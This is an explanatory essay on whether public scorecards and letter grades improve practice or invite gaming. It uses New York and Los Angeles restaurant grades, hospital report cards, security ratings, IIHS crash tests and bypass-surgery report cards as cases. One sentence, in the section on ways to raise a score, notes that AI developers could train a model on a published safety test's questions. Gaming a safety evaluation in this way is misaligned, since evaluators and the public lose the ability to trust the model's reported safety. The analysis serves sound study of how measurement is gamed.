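# Do public security scorecards and letter grades improve practice or invite gaming?

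## How a public grade is made and what it is meant to change

A public grade is a letter, number or star rating that summarizes several measurements of one party. Health departments grade restaurants, governments have graded hospitals and schools, and private companies and researchers now grade web servers, corporate networks, software flaws and AI developers. A scorecard is a published table that grades several parties on the same measurements. The grader is the body that assigns the grade, and the graded party is the restaurant, website operator or company that receives it.

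Graders usually hope that a published grade will make the graded party safer. Under an ordinary safety rule, a government orders a company to do something specific and punishes it for failing to. A published grade carries no such order and leaves the response to the company's discretion. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of eight American disclosure schemes, makes this difference central to its account. The dispute over grades is about how companies use that discretion. Some repair the fault, while others find an easier way to get a better letter, and which they do may depend a good deal on how the grader built the grade.

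### One inspection in New York

New York City has required restaurants to post letter grades since July 2010. Inspectors give points for violations, so a lower score is better. Suppose an inspector finds a tray of fried chicken wings at 115°F. Hot food must stay at or above 140°F, and one item below that temperature adds 7 points under the table that accompanies *Posting Letter Grades*, in the Rules of the City of New York. Two items would add 8 points, and four or more would add 10. The inspector also finds a wiping cloth outside its sanitizing solution (5 points) and no "Wash hands" sign at the sink (2 points), which brings the total to 14.

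New York City gives restaurants more points for violations it considers more dangerous. According to the Health Department's *How We Score and Grade* (2012), a public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, starts at 7 points, a critical violation at 5 and a general violation at 2. The inspector adds points if the violation is more extensive. If the kitchen cannot correct the food's temperature before the inspector leaves, that violation alone adds 28 points.

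The department uses two cut-offs to turn the total into a letter. A cut-off is the score at which one grade changes to the next or a duty begins. A total of 0 to 13 earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. The kitchen with the cool wings has a total of 14, so it misses an A by one point. If the sign had been posted, its total would have been 12.

The department does not issue a B on the first visit of an inspection cycle. The restaurant keeps its old card, if it has one, and an inspector returns unannounced, typically within a month. If the second visit also ends at 14 points, the department gives the owner two cards, a B and a "grade pending", and the owner may post either until a hearing at a city tribunal. If the tribunal dismisses the charge about the sign, the score falls to 12 and the department issues an A. The owner must post the card on the front window, door or outside wall,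 within five feet of the entrance and between four and six feet above the ground, where people walking past can see it.

### The five steps

Every grader chooses indicators, measures them, combines the results, sets cut-offs and publishes the grades, though seldom as openly as in New York.

An indicator is one thing the grader measures, such as the temperature of a tray or the presence of a sign. New York's indicators are nearly all conditions in the kitchen, and none is a count of sick customers. There is a practical reason for this. Jin and Leslie (2005) point out in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards* that most people who get sick from a meal recover at home, and no authority hears of them. The grader therefore measures conditions it believes lead to harm, and the grade's accuracy depends on whether that belief is correct.

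An inspector who takes temperatures on an unannounced visit gathers stronger evidence than a grader who reads a company's answers to a questionnaire, but even the inspector sees only that day's conditions.

The way violations are combined into a score can determine the letter grade. When a New York inspector finds both rats and flies, the department counts only the worse of the two. A few rat droppings (5 points) and a moderate number of flies (7 points) therefore add 7 points to the score instead of 12.

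Converting scores to letters discards information. Kitchens with 14 and 27 violation points get the same letter, while a kitchen with 13 gets a better one. An owner at 14 therefore has a much stronger reason to lower the score by one point than an owner at 20.

Publishing covers where and when people see the grade. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosed facts change behaviour only when they fit the way people already make decisions. A grade card by a restaurant's door reaches diners while they are choosing where to eat. Hospital report cards mostly don't reach patients this way. Surveys suggest that patients pay them little attention and rely on advice from doctors, relatives and friends.

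Graders also revise these steps. Tightening means raising the requirements for a grade, so that a party whose practice hasn't changed gets a lower one. Los Angeles County scores restaurants down from 100 points and gives an A at 90 or above. It used to deduct 4 points for each major violation, so a restaurant with two major violations and no other faults scored 92 and kept its A. The county then added a further 3-point deduction for two or more major violations (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, *Point Deduction Modifications to the Food Official Inspection Report*, 2016), so the same restaurant now scores 89 and gets a B.

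### Score, practice and outcome

People who say that a grade "works" may mean that the score rose, that practice improved, or that the outcome improved. Practice is what the graded party does, such as how its cooks store chicken. The outcome is the harm that the grader wants to reduce, such as illness, a security breach or an AI accident.

A restaurant's score, its hygiene and the rate of illness among diners can each change without the others. An inspector who rounds a restaurant up over a cut-off raises its score without making the kitchen any cleaner, and Jin and Leslie found signs of this in Los Angeles. Illness can also fall while every kitchen stays the same, if customers leave dirty restaurants for clean ones. Jin and Leslie call this a sorting effect, and they had to estimate it separately before they could conclude that restaurants had really improved.

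People can change their behaviour in response to published information without reducing the harm it was meant to reduce. Fung and colleagues say that such information has effects but is not effective. Their example is nutrition labels, which the US Congress required in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other illnesses. A shopper who uses the label to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has not lowered their risk of heart disease.

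The US public health agency, the CDC, presents New York's restaurant grades as an example of successful practice. It cites an evaluation that linked posted grades to better food safety practices, and adds that A restaurants tend to keep their A and that more than half of B restaurants improved their grade at the next inspection. The first finding is about practices and the other two are about scores, and the CDC gives no figures on illness. Some of the B restaurants would probably have improved anyway, because a kitchen inspected on a bad day will tend to look better on the next visit.

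### How a grade could change anything

Much of the vocabulary for discussing public grades comes from research on hospitals. In *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, Berwick, James and Coye (2003) described two routes from measurement to better care. In the selection route, customers compare results and go to the better provider, and the worse one improves to win them back. In the change route, managers learn of a fault and fix it, and nobody outside the organisation needs to see the result. Berwick and colleagues thought neither route was reliable, because the people who could choose often lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation to use the data, and many organisations lacked the capacity to improve.

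*Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) lists reputation as a third route, in which a poor public result damages an organisation's image and its managers act to repair it even if no customer has left.

A fourth way a grade can change practice is through anyone with power over the graded party. A buyer can refuse a contract, and an insurer can raise a premium. In New York, the regulator gives restaurant owners reasons to want a low score even if they don't care about the grade card in the window. According to the New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*, a restaurant that scores 13 or less on its first visit waits 11 to 13 months for its next cycle of inspections. A restaurant whose worse score in the cycle is between 14 and 27 waits 5 to 7 months, and one that reaches 28 waits 3 to 5.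 Lower scores also bring smaller penalties, according to a City of New York guide for small businesses.

These routes usually operate together, which makes it hard to know which one caused a change. In an experiment that separated some of them, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, followed hospitals in Wisconsin after an employers' purchasing group published a report on 24 of them in 2001. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. This design measures both the awareness effect, which is the change caused by telling a party its result in private, and the publicity effect, which is the further change caused by publishing it.

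Eight of the hospitals in the public report started with worse obstetric results than their mix of patients would predict. Two years later, only one still had such results. Among the hospitals that had started equally badly, two-thirds of those with a private report still had poor results, and so did almost as many of those with no report. By this measure, nearly all of the improvement came from publishing the results rather than from making hospitals aware of them.

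The numbers are small, though, and the 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random. A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, found that the private reports also helped. The public report had no measurable additional effect unless the researchers left out one large hospital whose results had worsened. Hibbard and colleagues found no shift in market share toward the better hospitals, which suggests that reputation was the more likely source of pressure. But more than 85 percent of doctors in the area belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so patients may have had little freedom to switch hospitals.

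Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue from the Wisconsin result and several comparisons between British health services that a grading system must threaten reputations to have an effect. Their main case is the star ratings that England gave its hospitals and ambulance services from 2001 to 2005. Reputation was not the only pressure there either, because the chief executives of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs.

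### Gaming, checkbox compliance and signal dilution

Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the outcome it is meant to measure. When American factories had to disclose their toxic chemical releases, total reported releases fell, but Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers made only "paper" changes by altering their definitions or estimation methods. Others may have switched to chemicals that were not on the official list and were perhaps more toxic.

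Checkbox compliance means having a required control in place in a form that gives little or no protection. The owner of the New York kitchen can tape a "Wash hands" sign above the sink, avoid 2 points and turn a B into an A, whether or not the cooks wash their hands. The owner may sincerely believe the sign helps. The city also adds 10 points when a worker fails to wash properly, which is a far better indicator of the danger. But an inspector can check for a sign on any visit, and can catch unwashed hands only by being there at the right moment. Much of the trouble with grades comes from this tradeoff between measuring what matters and measuring what is easy to check.

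Signal dilution occurs when a grade becomes less useful for telling parties apart because most hold the same grade, graders disagree or the criteria are out of date. LAist's *LA County health grade colors have changed. Here’s what it all means* reports that 96 percent of inspections in Los Angeles County from 2022 to 2024 ended in an A. Because A grades are so common, a diner there learns very little from one and much more from a B. The high share of A grades doesn't show that the scheme has failed, because a successful scheme could also produce it. A defender of San Diego County's cards told NBC San Diego that the letters are "not analogous to the grades issued in school" and show only that a restaurant met the standard. That is a reasonable thing for a card to show, but it makes the A a pass mark, so a restaurant that already has one can't improve its grade by getting cleaner.

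### Who grades whom, and who looks

Restaurant grade cards have the widest audience of the grades discussed here because anyone passing by can read them. Spam rankings list organisations by how much junk email leaves their networks. Researchers have published such rankings as experiments on public websites, where the most likely readers are the ranked organisations and their peers.

SSL Labs, a free online test from the security company Qualys, grades a web server's encryption settings with a letter. Anyone can run it on any public site, but the usual reader is the server's administrator, who may never have chosen those settings. Products and hosting providers apply default settings unless the customer changes them, so a site's grade can rise or fall because its supplier changed a default.

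Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell security ratings of whole companies. These ratings are largely "outside-in", meaning the firm builds them from what it can observe on the internet, without access to the company. The general public rarely sees them. Their main readers are customers checking a supplier and insurers pricing a policy, so any pressure on the rated company comes more from those readers' decisions than from public embarrassment.

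The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The scores are public, but their readers are mostly security staff, who use them to decide what to repair first, and auditors, who check whether the repairs happened. Each score rates a flaw rather than an organisation, so the pressure to act comes from rules that require organisations to fix anything above a cut-off, not from concern for their reputation.

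AI safety scorecards, such as the non-profit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade developers including OpenAI and Anthropic on their safety policies and practices. Anyone can read them, including legislators, journalists and the developers' own employees, who could act on them. Restaurant graders can compare their letters with hospital admissions, but no such record exists yet for the worst accidents that AI scorecards are about.

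## The case that published grades improve practice

People who favour published grades usually start from a problem economists call hidden quality. A diner can see the tablecloth but not the temperature of the fridge, and an online shopper can't tell whether the shop's server has the latest security updates. Spending money on things customers can't see wins an owner no extra customers. Sellers therefore have a reason to focus on what buyers notice and neglect the rest, as Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) explain in *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure rules.

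Los Angeles restaurants were in roughly this position before the county introduced grade cards in 1998. As Jin and Leslie describe it, inspectors came about twice a year, deducted points for violations and told staff what to fix. They issued no fines, the county closed a restaurant only in severe cases, and diners never saw the scores. Reputation improved hygiene a little. Chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, and restaurants in areas full of tourists, who rarely return, were dirtier. But a restaurant could still keep breaking the rules for years with little consequence.

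In computer security, much of the harm also falls on other people. Criminals send most spam from computers they have secretly infected, and the company that owns them may notice nothing while strangers receive the spam. Even a serious attack on a company may not hurt it enough to change its security budget. In Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Andrew Whinston, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that a 2013 data breach cost the retailer Target $162 million, a tiny fraction of its sales.

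### Why good sellers might disclose without being told to

Economists use the term "unravelling" for a well-known argument that sellers will solve the problem of hidden quality by themselves. Suppose five sellers offer products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller knows its own quality. Buyers know there is one seller at each level but not which is which, and they will pay $1 for each point of quality they expect.

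Suppose five sellers, numbered 1 to 5, offer products worth $1 to $5 respectively. If none discloses its quality, buyers expect the average and pay each seller $3. Seller 5 can do better by proving its quality and charging $5. The other four products are worth $2.50 on average, so seller 4 gains by disclosing too. That lowers the average for the remaining sellers to $2, so seller 3 discloses. Sellers 1 and 2 average $1.50, so seller 2 discloses. Buyers can then infer seller 1's quality from its silence.

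The same result holds for any number of sellers. If the sellers who don't disclose have qualities from 1 to *k*, their average is (*k* + 1)/2, which is less than *k* whenever *k* is greater than 1. The highest-quality seller in that group therefore gains by disclosing. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the argument to work by Viscusi, Grossman and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981. If the argument held in practice, a law requiring disclosure would waste money.

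Unravelling often doesn't happen. Even restaurants with good inspection results rarely published them until a law required it. Unravelling depends on many assumptions, and small changes to the example can stop it.

Suppose that proving quality costs $1.25. Seller 5 keeps $3.75 after paying, which is more than the $3 it would get by staying silent, and seller 4 keeps $2.75, which is more than $2.50. Seller 3 would keep only $1.75, but can get $2 by staying silent with sellers 1 and 2. The three worst sellers therefore stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart.

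Now suppose that proof is free, but half the buyers never notice when a seller is silent and assume that seller is average, worth $3. If a seller receives the average of what the two kinds of buyer would pay, seller 2 gets $2.25 by staying silent along with seller 1 and only $2 by proving its quality.

Real buyers do seem to make this mistake. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to respond. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many responders weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Film studios sometimes exploit the same weakness by releasing a film without showing it to critics when they expect bad reviews. According to research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, these films do better at first than films that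 critics have seen and disliked.

Unravelling also requires that sellers can prove what they disclose. A buyer learns little from a restaurant's sign saying that its kitchen is clean, or from a company's statement that it takes security seriously, because any restaurant or company can say the same.

Supporters of a mandatory standard grade think it fixes these failures. An inspector measures the restaurant, so diners don't have to trust the owner. Because every restaurant gets a card, they also don't have to notice when one is missing and guess why. Where a government already inspects, publishing the result adds little cost. American food labels offer some evidence that requiring disclosure matters. Before Congress required nutrition labels, makers of the fattier salad dressings tended to leave the information off, and sales of those dressings fell once it had to be printed.

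The theory doesn't support every mandate, though. Dranove and Jin note that if sellers stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them all to disclose can cost society more than the information is worth. A mandate can also discourage sellers from looking for their own faults. For example, a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies. A grader that does its own measuring avoids this second problem, which is one reason to prefer inspections to questionnaires.

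### How information gets from the reader to the kitchen

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil use the term targeted transparency for a government requiring particular organisations to publish particular facts in a standard form, with the aim of changing what those organisations do. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that the information must both fit its readers' decisions and become part of the everyday decisions of the organisations that disclose it.

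For a restaurant grade card to improve hygiene, some diners have to go elsewhere because of the letter, and the owner has to notice the lost trade and connect it with the card. The owner then has to respond with a habit, such as having a cook check the fridge temperature every morning. The scheme can fail at any of these points. If diners ignore the card, the owner sees no change in takings. If takings fall but the owner blames the weather, the owner won't start checking the fridge.

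Los Angeles is a useful case for this theory because the county was already scoring restaurants before it published the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post their grades, despite opposition from the state restaurant association. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health*, the supervisors wanted to put competitive pressure on restaurants with poor hygiene.

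Jin and Leslie think the form of the card had a lot to do with its success. California law already entitled diners to ask for a restaurant's latest inspection report, but few people will ask a waiter for one before ordering, and a check in Napa found that very few restaurants complied. An online database is easier to use, but people still have to look. Diners can see a letter in the window without asking or searching for it, and they already know what it means. Fixed deductions for each violation also leave less to the inspector's judgment, which gives diners more reason to trust the grade.

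They take seriously the complaint that an A describes one day's inspection. But scores in Los Angeles differed more between restaurants than between two visits to the same restaurant, so they argue that diners could still use the cards to judge where they were likely to find a clean kitchen. They suggest that the cards also made people more willing to try unfamiliar restaurants, which made restaurants compete harder. They estimate that the cards raised revenue at A restaurants and cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent, and they recommend standard criteria and compulsory cards in every American city.

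### A rating agency for security

Whinston and his colleagues wanted something similar for computer networks. In 2010 one of them, John Quarterman, asked people at two industry meetings which organisations sent the most spam, and nobody knew. Yet the data already existed, because anti-spam services list the addresses that junk mail comes from. In *Internet Cloud Layers for Economic Incentives for Internet Security*, Quarterman proposed turning those lists into regular public rankings. A second organisation would use the rankings to issue certificates, much like bond ratings, and insurers could charge companies with good certificates less.

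Quarterman drew on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for showing how communities manage shared resources. European villages kept their common pastures usable for centuries partly because everyone could see who was grazing too many sheep. On the internet, nobody could see who was doing similar harm, and Quarterman thought rankings would make it visible.

The group later made a more ambitious proposal. In *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, He, Lee and colleagues (2015) called for a government-sponsored national institution that would monitor every organisation's security and publish the results. It would track spam, phishing and other signs of trouble, and would work like the bond-rating agencies Moody's and S&P.

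The researchers expected the institution to help in two ways. Many organisations don't fully understand their security problems, and the institution would inform them. Others understand their problems but may see little reason to pay for repairs, and publication would make them fear losing customers to better-protected competitors. The researchers ranked organisations within their own industry, so that a bank would see how it compared with other banks.

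The researchers chose spam as an indicator because outsiders can measure it without an organisation's cooperation. The project's grant abstract, on the funding database Grantome, compares spam to a sneeze, which does little damage but suggests an illness. Because a national institution would be expensive, the group first ran a field experiment. Publishing spam reports reduced spam from the heaviest senders, but private reports alone did not.

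Bond ratings are an imperfect model for security grades because companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Dranove and Jin describe how the 2008 financial crisis drew attention to this conflict of interest. A government-funded evaluator that measures everyone without asking permission would largely avoid it. But in Quarterman's earlier version, email providers would buy their certificates and use them in marketing, which would create the same conflict.

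### A target and an argument for money

Grades may also help people inside the graded organisation who already want to do better. Managers never see the attacks that security spending prevents, but an engineer asking for money can show them a poor public rank. Detailed results also show where to start. In the spam experiment, each report listed the addresses that were sending junk mail.

Quarterman hoped that rankings would lead companies to reward the staff whose measures worked, and might even turn security from a cost into a source of profit. He offered no data on budgets to support this prediction.

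There is better evidence that manufacturers treat a grade as a design target. After the European Union introduced energy labels for appliances, manufacturers moved toward more efficient products. In some categories, so many models earned an A that regulators had to add A+ and A++. Loewenstein and colleagues report much stronger evidence of a response from manufacturers than from shoppers. Unlike most security grades, though, an energy label measures something very close to what regulators want to reduce, so a manufacturer that designs for a better grade mostly serves the regulators' goal too.

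### If few people read it

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject the idea behind all these schemes. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and a later book, they argue that disclosure rules generally fail because people don't use the information they are given. The typical reader is a novice facing a complicated decision, such as choosing a first mortgage, with an expert on the other side, and more information doesn't make the novice an expert. Legislators also keep adding disclosures, which compete with one another for attention. The article lists twelve pages of examples, including a rule that Californian funeral directors must tell customers that no sealed casket has been shown to preserve a body.

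Research on readers gives plenty of support to people who doubt that disclosure works. Loewenstein and colleagues, who favour disclosure, cite a study in which fewer than 3 percent of consumers read website privacy policies. In another, 75 percent thought that a site protected their privacy simply because it had a privacy policy. A 1984 review of about 400 articles on product warning labels found no measurable effect on behaviour or safety.

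A letter grade avoids part of this criticism because it takes much less effort to read than a privacy policy. Studies also find that people understand letters and stars faster than continuous scales. *Tmi?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, accepts many of their criticisms but argues for testing which disclosures work rather than presuming that they all fail.

Many grades have few readers, however simple they are, but supporters can reply that a grade can change the graded party even if customers ignore it. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. Most studies found that calorie labels had little or no effect on what customers ordered. But one study they cite, which compared fast-food menus between 2005 and 2011, found that chains with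 restaurants in places that required the labels added more healthy main dishes than other chains did. The average calories of the main dishes on offer, however, changed similarly in both groups.

Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies respond to information their customers ignore because managers overestimate how closely the public is watching, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. If overestimation is the cause, the effect may fade as managers learn that few people are looking, though a few capable readers might sustain it. American rules on disclosing hazardous chemicals at work seem to influence employers more than employees, and to have a greater effect where a union can interpret the information and act on it.

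For *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker interviewed 20 people who work on the disclosures of American mutual funds. The interviewees readily admitted that few ordinary investors read these documents, but writing them can still affect how a fund is run. It gives the fund's lawyers authority over its portfolio managers, because a lawyer can point to the published strategy and insist that the manager follow it. The yearly update also forces staff from several departments to check whether the fund still does what it promised.

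This is close to the engineer's argument for a budget, and it comes from people with direct experience. But they were describing their own work, and the study didn't measure whether investors ended up better off. Lytton and Tucker also say that the effect depends on credible enforcement by the financial regulator and the threat of shareholder lawsuits. A fund lawyer whose argument fails can warn of both, while an engineer whose company got a D from a private security grader may have only the company's reputation to appeal to.

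## The case that published grades invite gaming

An engineer whose company gets a D can use it to argue for a bigger security budget. But the manager who approves the money may ask only for a better grade, which is often cheaper than better security. Critics of public grades think this happens routinely, without assuming that managers are dishonest. A manager who cares about security but also answers to customers and insurers will put staff to work on whatever the grader checks, which leaves them less time for other work.

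On this view, the pressure that supporters rely on to improve security also makes the grade less reliable. Once customers and insurers act on a grade, every company has a reason to raise its score in the cheapest way available. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that works on unmeasured risks may get a lower grade than a rival that ignores them. Buyers can then end up worse off than with no grade at all, because they trust an A that no longer means what it used to.

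### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

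Goodhart's law can apply even when a regularity in the data is real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Suppose companies with a written breach-response plan suffer fewer breaches because careful managers tend to write such plans. If a grader starts giving points for plans, careless managers will write them too, and a plan will no longer show which companies are careful.

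The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law in the 1970s. Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's law because it predicts damage to the activity as well as to the number. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Neither law predicts how often the damage happens or how large it is, so a critic who cites them still has to show that a particular grade did harm.

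### Effort that a grade adds and effort that it moves

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled one way the damage can happen. An employer hires a worker for several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. The worker's attention is limited, so spending more of it on one task makes the others more of a burden. If the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the rest. The employer can't correct this with a bonus for the unmeasured tasks, because there is no measured result to base it on.

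In the standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on anything the test leaves out. If the teacher would have done some of that work anyway, out of interest or professional pride, a fixed salary may be better. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and know that workers respond strongly to bonuses. A public grade resembles a bonus because a company with a good grade gains reputation and sales.

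Suppose a company spends time each week on security work that a grader can measure, such as its website's encryption settings, and on work that the grader can't see, such as removing former employees' access to its systems. Suppose also that its protection is

protection = √(measured hours × unmeasured hours).

A company that splits ten hours evenly between measured and unmeasured work has a protection of √(5 × 5) = 5. A grader then starts publishing scores based on the measured hours, so the company moves to 8 measured hours and 2 unmeasured ones. Its score rises from 5 to 8, but its protection falls to √(8 × 2) = 4.

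A second company spent only 2 hours on each kind of work, which gave it a protection of 2. It reacts to the grade by adding 6 measured hours, so it also ends with 8 measured hours and 2 unmeasured hours, and its protection doubles to 4.

Both companies' scores rose to the same level, so no one can tell from the scores alone which company became safer. Whether the grade did any good overall depends on how many companies were like each one. If more than two-thirds were like the first, average protection fell.

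Before the grader published anything, the measured hours predicted protection exactly, with 5 hours corresponding to a protection of 5 and 2 hours to a protection of 2. After publication, 8 hours corresponded to a protection of 4. The relationship collapsed as Goodhart described, even though nobody lied.

But this result depends on multiplying the hours, which assumes that each kind of work is of little use without the other. That is plausible when an attacker needs only one way in. If protection were the average of the two, the first company's move would not have changed its protection. The company could also have kept its protection at 5 by working longer, with 8 measured hours and a little over 3 unmeasured hours.

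Much of the dispute about grades is about whether they increase effort or shift existing effort toward what is graded. Supporters tend to think of organizations like the Los Angeles restaurants that had little reason to keep clean before 1998. Critics tend to think of organizations whose conscientious staff were already dealing with risks that no grader could see.

### Ways to raise a score

Shifting effort is only one way to get a better grade without improving protection. The table below sorts gaming by what the graded party manipulates and shows how to tell each kind from real improvement.

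| What changes | Example | How to tell it from improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | An inspector rounds a restaurant's score up to an A | A second inspector, who hasn't seen the first score, grades the same kitchen |
| The timing | A restaurant scrubs its kitchen only in the month when it expects a return visit | The inspector also visits when the owner has no reason to expect it |
| The scope of what is examined | A carmaker strengthens only the side of the car that the tester crashes | The tester crashes the other side |
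| The form of a control | A website sends browsers a security instruction with settings too weak to stop an attack | Someone tries the attack |
| The choice of clients | A surgeon turns away patients who are likely to die | Researchers follow everyone who needed the operation, including those turned away |
| The last points before a cut-off | An owner with 14 points puts up a "Wash hands" sign and gets 13 | Researchers look for a cluster of scores just inside the cut-off, then check whether the changes behind them reduce illness |

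Each test measures the graded party again in a way it hasn't prepared for. If the party really improved, the new result should agree with the grade. Similar checks apply to AI developers, who could train a model on the questions in a published safety test.

A cluster of scores at a cut-off needs careful interpretation, because it can come from lenient inspectors or from owners who were a point short of an A and then repaired the fridge. The timing test is similarly hard to interpret, since a kitchen that is clean for one month does protect that month's diners. Changes of scope are even harder to classify. Strengthening one side of a car protects the person sitting there, and the rating misleads only people who think it covers everyone in the car.

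### The side of the car that nobody crashed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit funded by car insurers, has published crash-test ratings since 1995, rating vehicles good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a vehicle's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. The test imitates the front corner hitting a tree or a pole, a crash that bypasses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal collisions. Most models did badly at first.

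Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then got a good rating. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and ran the same crash on the passenger's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further in the passenger-side crash than in the driver-side one, and the passenger's door came open.

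A buyer was unlikely to spot the difference. Even with the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but both had substantially more damage to the passenger's space. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identified this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the gap in ratings.

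Part of the gap has explanations other than gaming. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals can also brace the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, because people often drive without a passenger.

But IIHS engineers also found good reason to blame the incentive. They ran an older test, which strikes 40 percent of the vehicle's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. Both vehicles did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Testers in countries with right-hand-drive cars already ran that test on the right, so companies selling worldwide had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, normally on the left, and in that crash the RAV4 was weak on the right. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the difference between the tests is hard to explain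 by engineering alone.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017, with a dummy in the passenger seat. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the first 13 cars tested had a marginal or poor structure. These cars were a different class of vehicle from the SUVs, so the two sets of results don't measure the improvement precisely. IIHS also made an acceptable or good result a condition of its highest award for 2018 and extended the requirement to its second award for 2019 (IIHS, 2018). To rate more vehicles, IIHS accepted carmakers' own test videos and data, with occasional audits.

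A similar gap had opened between the front and back seats. According to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023), people wearing seat belts in vehicles from model year 2007 onward had a 46 percent higher risk of a fatal injury in the back than in the front. Carmakers had made the front safer with better seat belts and airbags, because the test dummy sat there, and left the back as it was. When IIHS put a second dummy behind the driver, only four of 13 midsize SUVs got a good rating, though all 13 did well on the original front-seat criteria.

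In both cases, the tested seat improved while the neglected seats stayed behind. This looks more like the company that began with 2 hours and 2 hours than the one that began with 5 and 5. The tested seat also became safer on the road. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones.

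IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute was assessing its own programme, and it assumed that the share of good-rated vehicles would never have risen without the tests. Carmakers would probably have made some of those improvements anyway. But saving even a fraction of that many lives would be a large benefit, and a critic who uses the crash tests as an example of gaming has to explain it.

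### The patients surgeons turned away

Critics have a stronger case in heart surgery, because researchers found that some patients' health got worse. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990. Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and individual surgeons in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that a state database doesn't record.

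Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. For 900 of them, the operation carries a 1 percent risk of death. For the other 100, the risk is 10 percent with the operation and 20 percent without it. The database doesn't distinguish between the two groups. If surgeons operate on everyone, 19 people die, and the published death rate is 1.9 percent. If they turn away the 100 sickest, 9 of their 900 patients die, and the published rate falls to 1 percent. But 20 of the people they turned away die, which brings the total to 29.

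*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this pattern in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. It compared bypass patients with heart attack patients. Most bypass operations are planned, so a surgeon can refuse one, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the patient usually goes to hospital whatever the surgeons there would prefer. The study measured how sick patients already were by the hospital care they had received in the previous year.

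After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Their hospital use before surgery fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent, depending on the measure and on when the researchers assumed the report cards took effect. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, so the population as a whole had not become healthier. In an earlier survey, 63 percent of surgeons reported that they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

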